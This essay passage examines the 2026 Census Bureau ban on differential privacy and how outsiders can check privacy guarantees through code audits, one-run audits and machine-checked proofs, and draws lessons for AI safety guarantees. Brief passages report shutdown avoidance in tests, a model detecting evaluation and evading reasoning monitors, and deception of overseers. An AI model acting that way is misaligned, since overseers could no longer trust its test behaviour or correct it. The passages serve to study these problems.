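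The order does not mention differential privacy. It defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values, and the Census Bureau interprets this definition broadly. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) describes a public session on 2 August where the Bureau's leaders explained which methods they can still use.

| Method | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Giving an age range instead of an age | Preferred |
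| Suppression | Leaving a figure out | Last resort |
| Random rounding | Turning a 3 into a 0 or a 5 by chance | Possible after review, but not for the 2030 census |
| Swapping | Exchanging households between towns | Banned |
| Synthetic data as the final protection | Replacing real answers with generated ones | Banned |
| Added random numbers, including differential privacy | Publishing 203 instead of 201 | Banned |

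Random rounding seems to be a form of noise. If the Bureau rounds 3 up to 5 with probability 60% and down to 0 with probability 40%, it is in effect adding a random number that averages zero.

The order covers methods the Bureau was using long before 2020. Dwork and the co-signers point out that the Bureau has used swapping in the census since 1990, added noise to its workforce indicators since 2002, and protected its commuting statistics with differential privacy since 2008.

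### The case for the ban

In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, the Census Bureau said that noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of its statistics, and it called the order a positive shift. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said at the August session that the Bureau "will collect data and disseminate more or less what it's collected".

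Supporters also consider the older methods more transparent, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026). This is a real advantage, because a reader who sees "30 to 39" knows what the Bureau has withheld, whereas 203 looks like an exact count even when it isn't. But swapping is even less transparent than differential privacy, since the Bureau kept its swapping rate secret.

The argument from accuracy is weaker. Suppose the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest 10. The average error is about 2.5 people and never exceeds 5, whereas random noise with the same average error will occasionally be off by 15. For a single figure, rounding is arguably better. But if a planner wants the total population of 100 hamlets with 4 people each, rounding gives her 0, because each hamlet is rounded down to 0. With noise, her total would typically be within about 35 of the true figure of 400. The Bureau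 could publish that total separately, but it can't anticipate every combination of places people will need.

### The case against it

The order leaves Title 13 in force, so the Bureau must still prevent anyone from identifying a person's answers. Desfontaines expects future statistics to be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". Dwork and her co-signers expect less useful statistics, weaker protection or both.

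They give an example with breweries to show that coarsening can fail at both tasks. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect individual businesses, the Bureau publishes only totals that combine two of them. Suppose they are:

- All beer-related businesses in North Bend: 17 employees
- All beer-related businesses in South Bend: 28
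- Both breweries: 32
- Both bottling companies: 13
- The two businesses with public shareholders, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company: 20

The third and fifth totals add up to 52. That sum counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice, and those of the South Bend brewery and bottling company once each. Subtracting South Bend's total of 28 leaves 24, which is twice the number of employees at the North Bend brewery. That brewery therefore has 12 employees, and the figures for the other three businesses follow by subtraction. Yet a would-be brewer still can't look up how many people work in brewing in either town.

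The Bureau could prevent this by withholding one of the totals, but only if somebody notices the danger among billions of statistics. With differential privacy, the composition rule limits the total damage from all releases, including combinations nobody has checked. According to Hart, the Bureau hasn't said what will replace this accounting.

Dwork and the co-signers also say the order reflects political interest and bypassed legally required procedures. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, who now heads the White House budget office. The group complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine the citizenship status of individuals, even if the census asked about it. It may have meant only that counts of non-citizens would be unreliable, but taken literally, it was objecting to a protection that Title 13 requires. Bureau officials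 denied that the order had political aims, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

Many people who disliked the 2020 system also oppose the ban. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organisations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce in September to complain about delays it blamed on the order. IPUMS, the data service that Ruggles founded, signed the letter.

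### Effects so far

The ban first disrupted the schedule of the American Community Survey, the yearly source of most local statistics on income, housing and education. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year estimates indefinitely. They came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual.

CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the new tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of missing data. This is mildly reassuring, but it was an easy test, because most of these tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people and the Bureau doesn't expect the survey to comply fully with the order until 2029. The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. The Census Bureau (2026) announced on 4 December that it was working to release the next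 set in January 2027.

Smaller places could lose more data. Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) warns that even county figures may be hard to publish there. APDU also notes in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that schools use counts of children by single year of age for planning, and that the Bureau might have to merge these counts into five- or ten-year age groups.

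Accounts of the August session conflict on how much data will disappear. Hart, who attended, reports that the Bureau's leaders said they would not discontinue any statistical products. Talking Points Memo, relying on attendees' notes, reports that the leaders confirmed that entire datasets would be lost. A product can continue with far fewer tables, which might explain part of the disagreement. Michael Hawes, who chaired the session for the Bureau, said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable."

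The Bureau will keep adding noise to its employment statistics for years, because about a dozen states supply records under agreements that require noise, and those agreements must first be renegotiated. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and invite comments.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts. The dispute has also become connected to a larger one about whom the census should count. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* (2026) reports a proposal to leave non-citizens without green cards out of the 2030 census and to drop the questions on race and ethnicity. APDU says officials are using the disclosure order, whose stated purpose is accurate data, to justify removing some demographic information. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that public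 comments on the proposed changes closed on 13 October.

### What an AI safety guarantee could meet in public

The Bureau had to defend noise that caused visible errors, such as 14 people listed as living in the Chicago River, when nobody could point to a person whom the noise had saved from exposure. A guarantee against catastrophic AI actions would have the same problem. Users would notice every refusal and delay, but not the catastrophes that the guarantee prevented.

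The obvious response is to demonstrate the danger in advance, as the Bureau tried to do. Its experience suggests including a control group from the start, because critics spent years arguing that the first test proved nothing before Abowd and colleagues published a better one. AI researchers are open to the same criticism. For example, the shutdown avoidance in Schlatter's tests disappeared in a follow-up with clearer instructions. If a developer had used the original figures to justify an expensive guarantee, sceptics could have cited the follow-up against it.

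Being open about error also hurt the Bureau. Swapping had distorted the census for decades without much public anger, because nobody outside the Bureau could measure the distortion. TopDown's final output was about as accurate, but the Bureau published how it worked, which made the errors impossible to ignore. An AI company that announced a 1 in 10,000 chance of its system deceiving an overseer would probably look worse than a competitor that announced nothing, even if the competitor's system deceived people far more often. Voluntary disclosure puts the first company to disclose at a disadvantage, so a regulator would have to require every company to report this probability. It would also help to publish the error rate of whatever the system replaces, such as human advisers. The Bureau's critics rarely compared the noise with the three quarters of a million people missing from Florida's count.

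Mathematics can't determine what ε should be. Hawes said at the August session that balancing accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision", and Hart argued that the Bureau had long presented ε as a technical matter. The Bureau's committee had consulted users and raised ε substantially in response, but Congress had given it no mandate for the trade-off it chose, so the choice was easy to attack as the preference of a few experts. A safety committee that decided how many deaths per million years of operation are acceptable would be in an even weaker position.

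However, politicians won't necessarily make the choice more carefully. The administration could have made the statistics more accurate by telling the Bureau to raise ε further. Instead, it banned the whole family of methods, which also removed the means of calculating how much protection remains. Opponents of an AI safety threshold could likewise abolish the risk measurement along with the threshold. A law that required developers to keep measuring the risk, whatever level the government accepts, would at least make the next change to that level visible.

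The Bureau's definition persuaded privacy researchers, but most people who work with census tables wanted to know whether they could still plan a school or draw a district. For a long time, the Bureau answered with test files that they had to analyse themselves. The letter from The Census Project suggests that many of these users could have been allies. Its signatories include home builders, county governments and paediatricians, who depend on detailed figures and on people's willingness to answer. They organised to defend the Bureau's methods only after the department had banned those methods.

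Although differential privacy is now banned, Title 13 still requires the Census Bureau to protect people's answers, so the Bureau must keep looking for a way to do it. No such law requires a company to keep a voluntary safety guarantee, and if the company abandoned the guarantee, nothing would oblige it to find another.

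## How can outsiders check that a guarantee holds?

A company can promise differential privacy in good faith and still fail to provide it. The proof covers an algorithm on paper, but a program handles the actual data, and small differences between the algorithm and the program have repeatedly broken the guarantee. Anyone relying on the guarantee has to check the program as well as the proof.

### True theorems, faulty programs

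The proof for a noisy count assumes that the noise can take any value on the number line, but computers can store only some of those values. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that this breaks the guarantee. The usual program generates noise by picking a random number between 0 and 1, taking its logarithm and multiplying by the noise scale. The noise it generates skips many of the numbers that the computer can store. Adding the true count shifts these gaps, and a count of 200 shifts them differently from a count of 201. Some published values are therefore possible with only one of the two counts, so they reveal whether Alice is in the data. Similarly, if the noise were always an even number, anyone could tell an odd count from an even one, however large the noise was.

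The gaps affect only the last few digits, but adding more noise doesn't hide them. At a nominal ε of one in a million, a single answer was still enough to rule out one of two neighbouring datasets almost 40% of the time. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time had this flaw. Mironov used it to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records from one of them, PINQ, with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below one in a million.

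Rounding the published answer to a coarse grid can fix the flaw. Rounding only the noise doesn't work, because two true answers that differ by less than one grid step then never produce the same output. Slides by Desfontaines (2023) list IBM's library as still vulnerable eleven years later, with a fix for Laplace noise but not for other kinds. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise, including the noise used to train neural networks privately.

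*Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) reports a more basic error in essentially every library. Suppose a program stores totals as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the total is 255 and one more person adds 1, the total goes back to 0 because the program can't store 256. That person has changed the total by 255, but the program adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1. Real programs have much higher limits, but an analyst who can choose how to transform each record before they are added up can push the total to the limit. Rounding errors in sums of decimals can cause similar jumps.

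In all but 3 of 20,000 runs of one test with a nominal ε of 0.5, Casacuberta and colleagues could tell which of two neighbouring datasets a library had used. A true ε of 0.5 would limit anyone to about 62% correct guesses on average. They consider the danger less immediate when a data holder publishes fixed statistics instead of letting outsiders choose the queries. Mironov had warned of a similar problem in 2012, but hardly anyone noticed. Casacuberta and colleagues found the errors while writing proofs for the code of OpenDP, an open-source library.

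Sometimes a proof is correct and the program works as its developers intended, but the proof is about a different algorithm from the one the program runs. The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that each training step uses examples chosen at random, independently of the other steps. Choosing examples this way is inefficient with large datasets, so most programs shuffle the data and split it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD for deep learning, noted that batches were made by shuffling in practice, but assumed independent selection to simplify the analysis.

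*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this matters. Suppose training makes one pass through the data in 10,000 steps. With independent selection, there is a 37% chance that training never uses Alice's example. With shuffling, training uses it exactly once, and the batches without it help an attacker work out where it is. At a low noise level (σ = 0.5, with δ = 10⁻⁶), the usual analysis gives an ε below 1.96, but the true value with shuffling is above 10.99. The bound on how much probabilities can change rises from a factor of about 7 to about 59,000. Both *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) and *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describe this mismatch as common in practice.

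### How an audit works

An audit can expose such errors even if nobody has spotted them in the code. To audit a training program, the auditor:

1. chooses a test record that a model is likely to memorise, such as an image with the wrong label;
2. trains many models with the record and many without it;
3. picks a rule for guessing whether a model's training data included the record, for instance by checking whether the model makes an unusually small error on it;
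4. counts how often the rule says "yes" for models trained with the record (the true positive rate, TPR) and for models trained without it (the false positive rate, FPR).

Differential privacy requires TPR to be at most e^ε · FPR + δ, because applying the rule is post-processing. Rearranging this gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Before using the formula, the auditor lowers the measured TPR and raises the measured FPR to allow for luck.

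In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a newly published variant of DP-SGD that seemed to beat the state of the art by a factor of 30. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy at reading handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditors took one extra image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a small checkerboard in its corner. They trained 100,000 models on the usual 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one.

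| | Trained with the test image | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| "Yes" guesses | 4,922 | 174 |
| Rate after allowing for luck | at least 4.491% | at most 0.274% |

If the claimed ε were right, a rule with a false positive rate of 174 in 100,000 could say "yes" for at most about 216 in 100,000 of the models trained with the image. The corrected rates give

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.80

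This is more than ten times the claimed value, and the chance that luck explains the difference is below one in ten billion. The auditors had chosen the image and the guessing rule in trial runs and discarded the models from those runs, so that lucky choices couldn't inflate the result.

The cause was a simple mistake in the code, which divided the sensitivity by the batch size even though the calculation had already accounted for it. This made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar bugs. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

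Detecting smaller errors requires a more sensitive audit. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) detected a program that reported an ε of 1.27 when the true value was 1.57. The older way of calculating the bound missed the same kind of error even when the true value was 2.17.

### One training run, or none

Training a large language model a thousand times just to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduced the number of runs to one by planting many test records at once. The auditor tosses a coin for each record to decide whether to include it. After training, she ranks the records by how well the model seems to have learned them, then guesses "included" for those at the top and "excluded" for those at the bottom. She can skip the ones in between.

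If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the same limit as for a randomised response. A simple estimate of ε is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of right guesses to wrong ones. Because the coin tosses are independent, planting 5,000 records in one run is nearly as informative as 5,000 separate runs, as long as δ is small.

In an idealised example with 100,000 records, the auditor gets 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right. A simple estimate of ε is ln(1,439/71), or about 3.0. After allowing for luck and a δ of 10⁻⁵, she can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.675. The true value is 4.38. The bound is loose partly because it must also hold for unusual algorithms that occasionally reveal many records at once.

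Steinke and colleagues also audited real training runs on 50,000 small photographs, 5,000 of them test records. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. Planting the test records reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. But this auditor could see every training step and insert artificial gradients. An auditor who could only add images and examine the finished model got much weaker bounds when the training data also contained many ordinary images.

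Researchers have since tried to close this gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) improves the guesses of an auditor who sees only the final model, and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) further improves one-run audits. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) and *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) study how much such audits can achieve.

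All these methods require someone to plant records before training starts. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes this requirement. The auditor takes a released model, a set of records that were in its training data and another set that weren't. The two sets may differ in ways unrelated to leakage. If the training data ends in 2025, for example, someone guessing which records were in it could do well just by looking at dates. The method corrects for such differences, so its result is only as good as the correction. Someone also has to tell the auditor which records the developer used.

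### Upper and lower bounds on risk

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on the privacy loss, ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. In one of the photograph experiments, the true ε was between 1.8 and 4. If the audit's figure is higher than the proof's, there is a mistake somewhere. If the two figures are close, neither bound can be tightened much. A wide gap means the proof is too cautious, the audit's attack is too weak, or both, and its size measures how much remains unexplained.

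AI safety tests usually provide only the lower bound. If testers get a model to help with a forbidden task in 30 of 1,000 attempts, they have shown that the model can fail and roughly how often those prompts work. If none of the 1,000 attempts works, they have learned very little about untried prompts. Tests can give an upper bound on the failure rate if real use resembles the tests, as with the car that drove a million miles, but attackers look for situations the testers missed.

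A further problem with testing AI systems is that a language model may be able to behave better because it is being audited. DP-SGD can't do this, since it treats a planted record like any other. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, since a model might misbehave in an artificial scenario because it treats the scenario as a game.

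Auditors could check some relative guarantees for AI systems much as they check differential privacy. Suppose a developer claims that its maintenance agent is at most twice as likely as human staff to take any given action. If the staff skip a required safety check in 100 of 10,000 jobs and the agent skips it in 500 of 10,000 similar jobs, the claim is almost certainly false. An auditor can show this without the model's weights or a definition of catastrophe. But the method works only for actions that happen often enough to measure their rates, and catastrophic ones are far too rare.

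### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof can rule out from the start some of the errors that an audit would find only in a finished program. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a collection of differentially private programs and proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proofs, which cover the basic properties of differential privacy, including composition, and the programs that draw the noise.

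SampCert avoids Mironov's problem by using whole-number noise and exact arithmetic. Amazon Web Services uses it in its differential privacy products. Verification hasn't made it slow, since its program for generating Gaussian noise runs more than twice as fast as an earlier unverified one by the researchers who designed the method.

Users don't have to read all 12,000 lines. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains in *Lean* that people have to trust only a small core program that checks proofs, and that they can export a proof and check it independently. SampCert's users still have to trust Lean's compiler, the operating system's random numbers, and 57 lines of C++ that connect the verified code to a running computer.

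SampCert's proofs don't yet rule out leaks through a program's running time. Casacuberta and colleagues report that Jin's group used timing to attack other programs that draw whole-number noise. Verifying the noise generator also doesn't show that the rest of the program requests enough noise, so it would not have prevented the bug in backpropagation clipping or the mismatch that Chua and colleagues found. Preventing those errors would take a proof about the whole training program.

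Such proofs used to require a lot of expert labour, but AI has made them much cheaper. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 325 of them (45%) came with code that a computer can check. Willison (2026) describes an earlier release of ten results, on problems where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000, though Willison notes that it didn't say how many attempts failed.

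Once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Lean can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means what people want. The definition of differential privacy fits on one line, and researchers have spent twenty years looking for weaknesses in it. No definition of honesty towards overseers has had that kind of scrutiny. An AI system could perhaps prove that a simple reporting program follows Nayebi's truthfulness rule, but that rule permits selective reporting. If the AI system also wrote the specification, someone would have to read it closely enough to notice a harmful exception.

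Automated proof may also help people find better definitions. Near access-freeness, the copyright definition, was two years old when Aloni Cohen proved that a model can satisfy it and still copy. Researchers could ask AI systems to look for such counterexamples as soon as someone proposes a definition of safe behaviour. This seems one of the most promising uses of automated proof for AI safety, because a counterexample is useful even when nobody can yet prove anything about a real system.

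Automated proof doesn't supply the facts that a safety theorem assumes. A guarantee for a medical agent would still depend on a model of the human body, and Lean can't check that model against real patients. Also, if a large trained network behaves badly on some input, no correct proof will show that it doesn't.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

Each way of checking a privacy guarantee requires a different kind of access.

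| Check | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Checking the proof | A full description of the algorithm, with its ε, δ and unit of protection |
| Reading the code | The source code, and evidence that the company runs it |
| Audit with many runs | The training program, and the computing power to run it hundreds of times or more |
| Audit with one run | Permission to plant records before training |
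| Audit with no extra run | The released model, and records known to be in or out of its training data |
| Machine-checked proof | The proof and the specification, and evidence that the company runs the verified program |

A company can grant much of this access without weakening its users' privacy. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the algorithm, so only the data and the random numbers have to stay secret. Tramèr and colleagues found the bug in backpropagation clipping easily because its developers had published their code.

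Evidence about AI risk is harder to share. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster.

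That reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help its competitors. But without those details, readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone can recalculate a published ε. The access was still useful, because METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which outsiders could hardly have established from public information.

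Regulators will face the same difficulty when the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment. Szyller argues that, for properties such as fairness, the best available evidence is often that someone ran attacks and found nothing. Without formal guarantees, he expects the assessment to become a box-ticking exercise.

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. Szyller describes commitment schemes, which let a company lock in its training data and settings now and reveal them later, so it can't secretly change them in between. Secure areas of computer chips can certify which program ran, and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a company carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. Both scale poorly, and someone still has to inspect the program. Szyller sums up the remaining problem with secure chips as "garbage in, attested garbage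 out". For example, a chip could certify that a company ran its deception test as described, but not that the test detects deception.
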